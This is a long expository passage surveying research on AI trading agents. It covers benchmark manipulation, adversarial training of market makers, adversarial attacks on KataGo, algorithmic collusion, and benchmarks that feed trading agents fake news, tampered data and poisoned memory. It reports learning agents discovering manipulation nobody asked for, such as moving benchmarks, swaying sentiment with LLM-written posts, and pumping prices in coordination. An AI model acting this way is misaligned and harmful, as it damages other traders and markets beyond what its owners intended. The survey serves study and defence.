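A manipulator may also profit outside the market it trades in, for example by moving a benchmark. A benchmark is a published figure, often calculated from market prices, that determines payments under other contracts. Suppose the benchmark is the last price of a share worth $100, and a trader holds a contract that pays $1,000 for every dollar by which the benchmark exceeds $100. With the linear pricing rule from the earlier example, buying 1,000 shares in small pieces raises the price to $105 at an average cost of $102.50 per share. The trader overpays by $2,500 for the shares but receives $5,000 from the contract.

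In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), a trading agent in a simulated market had outside holdings tied to a benchmark and learned to move the benchmark in its own favor. The others were zero-intelligence traders, which had no stake in the benchmark.

The manipulation reduced the market's total gains from trade, and the agent itself earned less from trading. But the agent gained more from the benchmark than the whole market lost. Shearer and Rauterberg conclude that, under natural assumptions, outsiders with the opposite stake in the benchmark are worse off.

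Kyle's pricing rule doesn't prevent this, because it makes manipulation unprofitable only within the market. A detector that measures profitability from the order book alone would show the trader losing money. The definition of spoofing may not apply either, since the trader can move a benchmark with purchases that it intends to complete.

### Intent when the program has learned

A law that depends on intent is hard to apply to learning agents. An agent trained to maximize a reward may find a manipulative strategy that nobody described to it. Its owner may have asked only for profit and may not know how the agent earns it. A court can't imprison the agent, and it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to intend something.

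Trading agents can learn to manipulate a market through social media posts as well as orders. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a reinforcement-learning agent control a language model that wrote posts for other simulated traders to read. The agent learned to increase its profit by manipulating the sentiment of the posts.

One reply is that courts already infer intent from evidence about programs. In Coscia's case, the rules for canceling large orders were strong evidence of intent because a person had asked for them. A learned strategy has no such rules, but prosecutors could examine how the owner designed the reward, the test results, and whether the owner kept running the agent after learning what it did. This would catch an owner who knew about the manipulation but not one who avoided finding out.

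Another reply is that lawmakers can require less than intent. Kluchenek (2013), in *Deterring Disruption*, describes two other bans in the same section of US law. One covers trades that "violate" bids or offers, such as buying above the lowest available offer, and doesn't require intent. The other covers intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading in the closing period, so it might apply to an owner who ignored the risk that an agent would manipulate a closing price.

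Dropping the intent requirement altogether would work poorly for spoofing, because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. A ban based on misleading effects would also leave room for dispute, as the split judgment in the Timber Hill case showed.

Recklessness seems a better standard for learning agents. They can learn to manipulate the market, so a firm that trains one has good reason to test for manipulation before letting it trade. The standard would still need a definition of manipulation that the firm could test for, and any test could miss strategies its designers hadn't thought of.

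Enforcement is slow even under a well-designed law. Coscia's programs traded in 2011, his trial began in 2015, and the appeals court ruled in 2017, but one of the firms that traded with him lost $480 in 400 milliseconds. A trading program therefore has to withstand manipulation that no one has yet identified. Its designer can prepare it by training it against opponents that learn to exploit it.

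## Training a trading agent against a learned opponent

In adversarial training, an agent trains together with an opponent whose reward is the agent's loss. Researchers call this adversarial reinforcement learning when both learn by reinforcement. The opponent searches for possible attacks, so the designer doesn't have to list them in advance.

### The game and exploitability

The agent and its opponent play a zero-sum game. If π is the agent's strategy, ρ is the opponent's and rₜ is the agent's reward in round t, the aim of training is to find the strategy that achieves

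V = max_π min_ρ E[Σ rₜ].

The agent should do as well as possible against whichever opponent is worst for it. After each batch of games, the algorithm shifts the agent toward actions that earned more and the opponent toward actions that cost the agent more. If the agent and opponent reach a Nash equilibrium, the agent's strategy guarantees it at least V on average. With neural networks and long games, they are not guaranteed to reach one.

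Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a given fixed strategy:

exploitability of π = V − min_ρ E[Σ rₜ].

Suppose the best possible strategy guarantees a market maker $100 a day, but the maker's actual strategy earns only $40 against the opponent that hurts it most. The actual strategy's exploitability is $60 a day. In a large game, nobody can calculate this directly, so researchers train an opponent and measure how much the maker earns against it. If the maker earns $70, the exploitability is at least $30. If the trained opponent can't push the maker below $100, the strategy may be safe, or the training may have missed an attack that works.

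### A market maker and an adversary

*Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) builds such a game on Avellaneda and Stoikov's 2008 market-making model, which has three parts.

**Price.** At each step, the price Z changes by a predictable amount and a random one:

Zₙ₊₁ = Zₙ + bΔt + σWₙ.

Here b is the drift, σ is the volatility, Δt is the length of a step and Wₙ is a normally distributed random number with variance Δt. A run has 200 steps of length 0.005. The price starts at 100, and with σ = 2 and no drift it usually ends within a few units of 100.

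**Orders.** The maker bids for one unit at a distance δ below the price and offers one at a distance δ above it. The two distances may differ. Customers accept each quote at an average rate of

λ = A·e^(−kδ),

so A measures how many customers there are and k how quickly they lose interest as the quote gets worse. With A = 140 and k = 1.5, the maker earns most at a distance of 1/k, or about 0.67. It then makes about 51 purchases and 51 sales per run and earns about 69. At a distance of 0.3 it would trade more often but earn only 54, and at 1.5 it would earn 44.

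**Inventory.** Purchases and sales arrive at random, so the market maker often owns some units or has sold more than it owned. Its wealth is its cash plus the value of its inventory at the current price. A maker that holds 8 units while the price falls by 5 loses 40, more than half of what it would normally earn in a run.

Spooner and Savani added an adversary that controls b, A and k. They trained makers in three settings:

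- **Fixed:** b = 0, A = 140 and k = 1.5 in every run.
- **Random:** each run has its own values, drawn from −5 to 5 for b, 105 to 175 for A and 1.125 to 1.875 for k.
- **Strategic:** the adversary picks values from the same ranges at every step, knowing the time and the maker's inventory. It learns alongside the maker.

They then tested all the makers in the fixed market. The table shows averages over 100,000 runs. "Risk" is the standard deviation of profit, and the second-to-last column is the standard deviation of the inventory left at the end.

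| Training | Profit | Risk | Profit divided by risk | Final inventory | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 | 1.42 |
| Fixed, with a small penalty on inventory | 66.1 | 7.4 | 8.94 | 2.97 | 1.44 |
| Random | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 | 7.14 | 1.36 |
| Strategic, controls b only | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 | 2.14 | 1.43 |
| Strategic, controls A only | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 | 7.76 | 1.46 |
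| Strategic, controls k only | 66.9 | 12.7 | 5.27 | 7.92 | 1.45 |
| Strategic, controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 | 1.44 |

Training against the full adversary cut the maker's risk by 44% and its profit by only 3%. Nothing in the maker's reward penalized risk or inventory, but it learned to keep its inventory small because the adversary made inventory expensive to hold. It barely widened its spread, so its customers paid little more to trade.

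Training in random markets helped much less than training against the adversary. When Spooner and Savani tested the market makers in random markets, the variance of profit rose by 98% for those trained in the fixed market and by 86% for those trained in random ones. The adversary's drift always hurts a maker that holds inventory, whereas a random drift is as likely to help it as to hurt it.

The maker learned nothing useful from an adversary that controlled only A or only k, because that adversary kept customers away all the time, whatever the maker held. The designer therefore still needs to know roughly what the main risk is to choose what the adversary should control. A designer who knows that the risk comes from inventory can instead penalize inventory directly, which achieved most of the same reduction in risk (second row of the table).

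### How close the training came to an equilibrium

Spooner and Savani proved that a one-round game has an equilibrium, both when the adversary controls only the drift and when it controls all three parameters. They didn't prove that their training method converges.

The one-round game explains what the agents learned. If b is now the expected price change over the round, the maker's best distances from the price are 1/k − b for its bid and 1/k + b for its ask. When it expects a fall of 0.1, for example, it bids 0.77 below the price and asks 0.57 above it, which makes a sale more likely than a purchase. The adversary's gain from a falling price is proportional to the inventory it expects the maker to hold, so the adversary chooses the steepest fall when the maker owns units and the steepest rise when the maker owes them.

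In the 200-step game, the adversary that controlled only the drift learned exactly this rule. As a further check, Spooner and Savani froze one player and continued to train the other. Neither changed its strategy, which suggests an approximate equilibrium. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the training method can find improvements.

This model is small enough to allow a stronger check. The maker's quotes depend only on the time and its inventory, which is limited to 50 units in either direction, so there are only about 20,000 possible situations. One could calculate the worst adversary for a trained maker by working backward from the last step. This would give a guarantee, but only against adversaries that keep b, A and k within the chosen ranges. Those ranges play the same role as the distance ε in a certificate for an image classifier.

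### Makers that may decline to quote

Real market makers can stop quoting when conditions are bad. The London Stock Exchange, for example, requires registered makers to quote for at least 90% of continuous trading. In *Robust Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023) repeated the 2020 experiment with a different learning algorithm and then let the maker quote on one side only or not at all.

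Their market makers that always quoted showed the same pattern but gave up more profit to reduce risk. Profit fell from 66.8 with fixed training to 57.7 with a strategic adversary, while risk fell from 11.3 to 3.5. Random training did much better than in 2020, with a profit of 61.0 and a risk of 4.1, so the large advantage of strategic over random training in the first study may depend on the learning algorithm. Unlike those in the first study, these makers also trained against an adversary that had already finished learning.

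Giving the market maker the option not to quote made almost no difference. The maker trained against the full adversary still quoted on both sides 99.6% of the time, and its ratio of profit to risk rose only from 16.54 to 16.64. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov suggest that the maker already controlled its risk through its quotes, and that declining to trade a single unit avoids little risk. The option might help more in a market where a customer could suddenly sell the maker a thousand units.

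### Clustered orders and price impact

In the original model, one order doesn't make the next more likely, and trades don't move the price. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Yang and Xu, 2026) removes both simplifications.

They model clustered orders with a Hawkes process, in which each trade temporarily raises the arrival rate. In one test market, a trade raises the rate from 140 to 180, and about half of the increase is gone three steps later. They also let each trade move the price against the maker by an amount ξ. If a customer buys at 0.67 above the price and the price then rises by 0.60, the maker earns only 0.07. In the one-round game, the maker's best response is to add ξ to the distance between the price and each of its two quotes.

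The new adversary controls the clustering and the price impact as well as b, A and k. The maker uses an LSTM, a network with a memory, to read its last 40 observations. Yang and Xu compared this maker in 19 test markets with makers trained by fixed training, random training and a version of the 2020 method. Their main measure is conditional value at risk, the average profit in the worst 10% of runs. The last row below gives each method's lowest result across the 19 markets.

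| Test market | Fixed | Random | 2020 method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Falling price | 9.0 | 15.2 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Strongly clustered orders | 7.9 | 15.4 | 14.9 | 24.3 |
| Strong price impact | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| Rising price, few customers, clustering and impact | −4.9 | −1.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Worst of all 19 | −5.1 | −1.8 | 1.0 | 7.1 |

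The new method beat the 2020 method in all 19 markets and beat random training in 18. The 2020 method beat random training in only 9, and Yang and Xu conclude that it isn't consistently more robust than random training.

That count is a little unfair to the 2020 method. Adversarial training aims to improve the worst case, and in its worst market the 2020 method did better than random training. Price movements also explain the pattern of wins. The randomly trained maker tended to finish a run owing about 1.5 units, compared with 0.5 for the 2020 method, so it made money when prices fell and lost money when they rose. It won in all five markets with a falling price and lost in all six with a rising one.

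In Yang and Xu's version of the 2020 method, the adversary also chooses the market's parameters once per episode, rather than at every step as in the original. It therefore can't keep moving the price against whatever the market maker holds. The original adversary could, and this made the market maker cautious.

None of the makers in this comparison seems to have learned very well. They earned 15 to 27 on average in the standard market, while makers in the 2020 study earned 65 to 67 with the same settings. The makers in this comparison trained for only about 4,000 runs, compared with a million in the 2020 study. The new method changed both the adversary and the maker's memory, so its lead doesn't show how much the stronger adversary contributed.

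Yang and Xu point out that low exploitability in one game doesn't carry over to a market that allows things the game didn't. Both adversarial methods seemed to reach an approximate equilibrium in training, but one did much worse in the test markets.

### An opponent that doesn't trade

The adversaries in these studies set market conditions but don't place orders, pay for anything or hold inventory. This makes them unlike real price manipulators, who have to trade, although *Robust Trading via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a short workshop paper, presents this kind of training as protection against price manipulation.

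The adversary is in some ways too strong, because it sees the maker's exact inventory, which a rival normally can't, and moves the price for free. Suppose the maker holds 10 units and the adversary lowers the price by 5. The maker loses 50, and the adversary's reward is 50. A trader whose orders move the price by 0.1 per unit would have to sell 50 units to cause the same fall. Buying them back would return the price to where it started, and the trader would have earned nothing. The maker would have lost money only if it had sold in the meantime. Training against an adversary that moves the price for free may therefore make a maker give up profit to avoid attacks that nobody would pay to make.

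In other ways, the adversary is too weak. It has no private information about the asset's value, so it can't buy from the maker just before good news. It also can't place false orders or look for a profitable round trip in the maker's pricing rule. False orders wouldn't mislead this maker anyway, because it observes only the time and its own inventory. They can mislead a real maker that learns from the order book, and this training doesn't test for that weakness.

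The adversary is also rewarded for the market maker's losses rather than its own trading profit, so the maker may never face strategies that real traders would find profitable.

### A rival that does trade

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) first trained an adversary that controlled the volatility and the number of orders, and trained a market maker, A, in the market the adversary created. They then fixed A's strategy and trained two more makers, B1 and B2, in a market with A. B1's objective was to maximize its own profit, and B2's was to minimize A's reward.

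The first tests put one market maker at a time into a market. A earned 506 when conditions were fixed and 626 when the adversary set them. B1, which had never trained with the adversary, earned 437 and 539 respectively. The paper concludes that B1 had gained some of A's resilience by training alongside A.

The evidence for this is thin, because an adversary that raises profits by almost a quarter isn't putting much pressure on them. The number of steps without a trade fell from 27 to 17, about what we would expect if the adversary had increased the flow of orders by a quarter. Its reward counted large inventories as harm, so it could succeed by sending too many orders even though each one was profitable. B1 quoted the same spread in both markets and may just have had more customers. A comparison with a maker that had never faced A would have helped settle this.

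The next tests put A in the fixed market with a rival.

| | A's profit | Rival's profit | A's share of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 506 | – | 100% |
| A with B1 | 193 | 275 | 37% |
| A with B2 | 81 | 261 | 16% |

A's training against the adversary gave it no protection from B2, which offered better prices. B2 quoted an average of 1.48 from the midpoint, and A quoted 2.52. In this simulation, a maker without competitors receives every order, however wide its quotes are. A had trained without competitors, so it had no chance to learn that wide quotes can lose customers.

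Hurting A also cost B2 little profit. B2 earned 14 less than B1 had, while A earned 111 less. This was ordinary competition rather than manipulation, and customers benefited from the narrower spread. But a designer who had tested A only against changing market conditions would have badly overestimated its profits.

### What happened in Go

In the board game Go, an opponent has the same moves as any other player, placing a stone or passing, and wins only if the other side makes worse mistakes. The game is zero-sum, its rules never change, and the best programs play far better than any human. Go is therefore a promising setting for training an agent without exploitable weaknesses, if that is possible at all.

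Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it had already trained against an opponent, but one that shared its blind spots. The attacking program instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query the copy's response to any position but had no access to its internals.

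The first attacker exploited a detail of the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. With a rule against early passing in place, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a weakness that was harder to fix. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is far stronger than the best humans. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker was trained with 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it lost to human amateurs.

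KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon won almost no games against the improved program, but after more training it won 47% when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. One was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which the attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the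 weakness came from the network's design.

| Defense | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Last attacker from the training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
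| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the first attack in the table, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from taking back a stone. Most of the other attacks are variations on the ring. A human who understands one variation can easily defend against the rest, but KataGo had to learn each one separately.

The defenses gave KataGo some protection. After nine rounds, it lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had already trained against. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against known ones. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into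 the defended program.

More recent evidence is informal. In August 2026, Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, weak-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). A month earlier, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). But that match didn't test for exploits. Shin received a two-stone head start and tried to protect it, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

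### From Go to markets

An attacker would have a harder time in a market in some ways, because it usually can't practice for free against a copy of its target, and each failed attempt on a live exchange costs money. It might practice on a similar program instead, but the ring attacker won only 6% and 4% of games against two other Go programs it hadn't trained against. The human expert did much better, because a person who understands a weakness can adapt the attack.

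In other ways, a trading agent would have an easier task than a Go attacker, which has to win by the rules of a fixed game. The trading agent can choose when to trade, which assets to use and when to stop. It also doesn't need to win most of the time, as long as its gains exceed its losses.

Adversarial training shows that an agent can resist the opponents found during training, but it doesn't limit what other opponents could gain. A neural network that has beaten a thousand trained opponents may still lose to the next one, whereas a regret bound covers every sequence of moves its assumptions allow. A firm can strengthen its evidence by training new attackers from scratch after the defense is finished, letting them trade for their own profit, and, if they fail, reporting how much computing power they used.

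Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could also defend itself by continuing to learn while an attacker looks for a weakness. A trading agent that retrains on recent data already does this, but retraining exposes it to data poisoning and makes earlier tests out of date.

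## What happens when several AI agents trade with one another

Most of the Go attackers trained against a fixed target. When several learning programs trade in the same market, however, they adapt to one another, and the outcome is hard to predict. Economists have no established equilibrium theory for such programs, and market data don't show which traders use which algorithms. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein therefore recommends studying them by simulation.

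### Q-learning

Many of these simulations use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a number, called a Q-value, for every action in every situation. The Q-value estimates the total reward the program will get if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each step, the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)].

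Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next situation. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α is the weight on the new experience, and γ is the weight on future rewards. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 10 and earns 4, and the best action in the next situation has a Q-value of 20. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new Q-value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 20) = 11.2.

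The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes tries another at random, less often over time. It has no model of the other traders, but its Q-values can still come to reflect how they react. For example, if its large orders lead rivals to trade aggressively in the next round, the Q-values of large orders will fall.

### Why informed traders might hold back

Suppose two traders, rather than one, know the asset's value in the earlier example of Kyle's model, where the asset is worth $100 on average. When they compete, the market maker breaks even with a price impact of about $0.0047 per share. The table shows what happens at this price impact if the asset is worth $110 and the noise traders' orders cancel out.

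| | Shares each trader buys | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 707 | $106.67 | $2,357 |
| Both hold back | 530 | $105.00 | $2,652 |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 530 and 795 | $106.25 | $1,989 and $2,983 |

The traders earn an eighth more if they both hold back, because they move the price less. But either could earn $331 more in that round by cheating. A cartel, in which competitors restrain themselves to share a monopolist's profits, therefore needs a way to punish cheats. If the other trader responded by competing, the cheat would lose $295 in each following round of this kind, so two rounds of punishment would more than cancel the gain.

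Cheating is hard to detect because the traders see the price but not each other's orders. In this example, cheating raises the price by $1.25, but so would noise traders buying 265 shares. One solution is a price-trigger strategy, in which each trader holds back as long as the price stays close to what it would be if everyone held back, and competes for a while when it doesn't. This works only if the noise traders' orders are small enough for cheating to stand out.

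### Learning not to compete

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning programs would find such strategies. They built a repeated version of Kyle's model in which learning programs acted as the market maker and several informed traders. They added investors who ignore news about the asset's value and buy more when the price is lower. The market maker set prices to limit both inventory costs and pricing errors, so prices could stay away from the asset's expected value. The informed programs based their decisions on the latest asset values and prices, and could not communicate.

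The programs often earned more than they would have by competing. Goldstein's chart shows high profits when there is either little noise trading or a lot, but not in between. The high profits have different causes in the two cases.

**With little noise**, the programs learned price-trigger strategies. When the price moved far from its usual level, they began trading about as aggressively as they would without collusion, which reduced everyone's profit. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders can sustain this kind of collusion only if noise is low and prices are fairly inefficient. Traders must be able to detect cheating from prices, but their own orders must not move prices so much that no profit remains to share. As the theory predicts, collusion was stronger when there were fewer traders and when they gave more weight to future profits.

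With a lot of noise, the programs traded cautiously because they had underestimated the profit from large orders. Suppose a program with α = 0.1 and γ = 0 has accurate Q-values of 10 for a large order and 8 for a small one. It places a large order, noise traders happen to push the price against it, and it loses 20. The Q-value of the large order drops to 7, so the program switches to small orders. If it has stopped exploring, it never corrects that estimate. With equally good luck, it would have earned 40 and raised the Q-value to 13, but it would then have kept placing large orders until the estimate drifted back toward 10. Because only overestimates are corrected in this way, the programs end up too cautious.

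In both cases, the market became less liquid and prices were less informative about the asset's value. But the two outcomes are not equally stable. Under a price-trigger strategy, a trader that cheats suffers for it later. With biased learning, nobody responds to cheating, so a rival with a better algorithm could trade more and keep the profit. Dou and colleagues note that this kind of collusion requires all the programs to be equally naive.

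### Pumping up prices

Goldstein also describes a 2025 follow-up by the same three economists, in which the learning programs could plan ahead instead of only reacting to past rewards. The market included trend followers, who buy after the price has risen. When the asset's value rose, the programs bought until the price was well above it, then gradually sold as the price came back down. They coordinated without communicating. Programs that used ordinary Q-learning did not trade this way.

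Such a plan can be profitable even under Kyle's linear pricing rule. Suppose each share moves the price by $0.005 and everyone trades in small pieces:

1. The programs buy 1,000 shares, raising the price from $100 to $105, and pay $102.50 on average.
2. Trend followers buy 400 shares at an average of $106, which raises the price to $107.
3. The programs sell their 1,000 shares at an average of $104.50, which lowers the price to $102.
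4. The trend followers give up and sell at an average of $101.

The programs earn $2,000 and the trend followers lose $2,000. Huberman and Stanzl's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that, apart from the trader's own impact, the price is as likely to rise as to fall, and trend followers make the next move predictable. They could protect themselves by learning to distrust a rise without news, but they would then miss some rises caused by traders who knew something.

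Planning programs threaten market stability more than cautious ones do. They make prices overshoot and then fall, whereas a cartel of informed traders makes prices respond too little to news.

### Prices that keep rising

Learning traders may also push up prices without misleading or punishing anyone. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a game between a market maker, which decides how strongly the price responds to purchases and to sales, and a taker, which decides how much to buy or sell. They represent the two sides of a whole market. Both hold cash and units of the asset and try to maximize their wealth, valuing each unit at the current price.

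A trade takes place at the price that results from it, which is also the expected price in the next round. Neither side therefore expects to gain from the trade itself. Its wealth changes only because the units it already owns change in value. If the taker buys with probability φ, purchases raise the price by a fraction a and sales lower it by a fraction b, then the expected gain of a player with I units at price P is

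[φa − (1 − φ)b]·P·I.

Both players own units, so both gain if the expression in brackets is positive. The maker can increase it by making the price respond more to purchases and less to sales, and the taker can do so by making larger purchases and smaller sales.

Foscari and colleagues prove that two players who learn by gradient ascent, changing their behavior in small steps in whatever direction increases their expected gain, will reach strategies that produce overpricing in finite time. Players who care about their wealth in the distant future also have an incentive to adopt such strategies. Overpricing here means that the price keeps moving further above what it would have been if trades had no effect on it. For example, if the taker buys half the time, each purchase raises the price by 2%, and each sale lowers it by 1%, the price will typically be about 63% too high after 100 rounds.

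But the wealth exists only on paper. The total amounts of cash and of the asset never change in this game, so the two players together can't turn higher prices into money. The model also has no trader who compares the price with the asset's value and sells when the price is too high. In a real market, such traders would try to bring the price down, though they might run out of capital first. If they failed, the harm would fall on people who rely on the price. Foscari and colleagues give the example of farmers who plant too much wheat because its price has risen for no good reason.

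### How much these simulations prove

Dou and colleagues deliberately used very simple learning algorithms to show how little sophistication collusion requires, and they call their study a qualitative proof of concept. But the results may depend on that choice. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained Q-learners in a similar market and found that the excessive caution disappeared if the programs updated the values of all actions after each round, including those they hadn't taken. They also cite a study in which firms that set prices with neural networks ended up closer to competition than Q-learners do.

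Q-learners also need a lot of training, and Tran and Yu's went through millions of rounds. A million rounds take about 43 trading days at one round per second, but about 4,000 years at one round per day. Programs that learned on a live market would lose money on their experiments during that time, while conditions and rivals changed. A firm could train its program in a simulator instead, but the program would then trade against rivals it had never trained with.

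The results also may not carry over to real markets. Goldstein argues that they should carry over better than experiments on people, because a program has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. This is a good reason to expect the same program to behave the same way in the same conditions, but a real market has more traders, and they use different algorithms. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said there was evidence of high-frequency trading programs starting to cooperate. This is a regulator's statement, not a measurement, and researchers can't easily check it without knowing who uses which algorithm.

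### Language models as informed traders

In October 2026, Tran and Yu mainly studied trading agents built on language models. In their version of Kyle's market, the asset takes one of five values in each round, and two informed traders learn the value before placing their orders. Each prompt explains the market in plain words, tells the agent to maximize its total profit, and includes the last 30 rounds and its own note from the previous round. The prompt doesn't mention competition or punishment. Each agent's opponent can adapt because it also sees the recent history, but it doesn't retrain during the game.

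High profits alone can't show whether the agents have formed a cartel. For example, in the market described earlier, a trader that always buys 53 shares for every dollar the asset is underpriced looks like a cartel member. If the noise traders' orders were a quarter smaller, 53 shares per dollar would be the competitive amount. The trader might not know either of these things.

Tran and Yu therefore tested directly for punishment:

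1. They saved a running market and made a copy with the same agents, histories and future random draws.
2. In the copy, they forced one agent to cheat for one round.
3. They let both markets continue and compared how the other agent behaved.
4. They checked whether the agent that cheated ended up with more money than in the original market.

In a cartel, the other agent would trade more aggressively in the copy, and the cheat would lose money overall. Agents that Tran and Yu had told to punish cheating did respond more aggressively, so the test can detect punishment.

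None of the uninstructed language-model traders punished cheating. They earned no more than competing traders would, so they had no cartel profits to protect. Some still looked like a cartel because they placed orders of about the same size regardless of how much noise trading there was. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, two agents using the small model Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 in a market with little noise trading and 1.37 in one with a lot. GPT-5.5 adjusted its orders correctly and scored close to 0 in both.

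Tran and Yu also trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning against copies of itself, so its opponent was learning too. It sometimes learned to order exactly the number the prompt gave as the asset's value. In one market, two such agents earned 15% more than competing traders, about as much as a cartel. But each placed the same orders when it traded alone, and neither reacted when the other cheated.

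The Q-learners gave a similar result. In the standard market, they cut their trading by 86% of the amount a perfect cartel would, and their profits were 46% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. But a trader that cheated gained 23% of a round's competitive profit, and its rivals did not respond. With much less noise, rivals did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. Dou and colleagues found stronger punishment at low noise. One reason may be that their market also contained investors who ignored news, which made prices less efficient.

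So far, these traders' extra profits come mostly from habits and learning errors rather than punishment. A rival can take such profits away by trading more, which is good for competition. But the agent's owner may mistake a habit for a strategy that will keep working against other opponents.

### Trading under manipulated conditions

Other tests measure how well language models trade when someone has tampered with their information. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models four versions of past cryptocurrency prices: the real data, one version with random noise and bursts of volume, one with altered trends and false breakouts, and one with false signals aimed at popular trading rules. It scored each model from 0 to 100 on a combination of its return, return relative to risk, share of winning trades and largest loss from a peak.

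Seven models scored between 32 and 34 on every version. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded, or just bought and held. If so, their scores are robust only in the trivial sense that a classifier is robust if it always gives the same answer. Letting one of the seven reason at length before acting changed its score by only 0.3 points.

The models that traded actively did better but varied more. Gemma3-27B scored highest on the real data, at 62.7, but only 34.2 with random noise. GPT-4o scored 43.1 on the real data and 49.1 with false signals. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 all scored about 47 and varied by less than 2.5 points between versions of the data. These three seem to combine activity and stability best. But the trading section had only six tasks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

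In Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, the attacks target an agent's news, data sources, instructions and memory. The agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks over one month of past prices. One agent chose its own tools and steps:

| Information | Return over the month | Volatility (annualized) | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices without news | 7.8% | 13.7% | 2.3% |
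| Prices with real news | 11.6% | 30.2% | 4.7% |
| Prices with fake news | 5.3% | 18.5% | 4.9% |

Real news made the agent more profitable but also led it to take much more risk, with up to 80% of its money in a single stock. When the news was fake, this risk-taking hurt its performance. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with fake news, and its portfolio never fell more than 1% from a peak. It kept about 73% of its money in cash, so less was at risk. Yan and colleagues attribute its apparent robustness to these structural limits rather than to any ability to recognize misinformation.

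The opponent in both benchmarks follows a script, so the false prices and headlines are the same whatever the agent does, and nobody makes money from its mistakes. An opponent that noticed which headlines moved the agent could repeat them and trade ahead of its orders. Yan and colleagues also left out fees and price impact, which made the simulated trades too cheap. This omission is common, and only 47 of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues reviewed had results that explicitly included transaction costs. A month of data is too short to show whether a difference of a few percentage points would last.

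### Agents that buy from and sell to each other

Outside financial markets, language models are starting to shop and sell on people's behalf. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated marketplace that researchers at Microsoft built to study this. Up to 100 customers each have an agent that searches for a restaurant or contractor, asks questions and pays. Up to 300 businesses each have an agent that answers and makes offers. A customer benefits only if the purchase includes everything they asked for, and benefits more if the price is low.

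When the search tool showed only the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with a realistic search tool. Going from 3 to 100 search results also reduced customers' total benefit, by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

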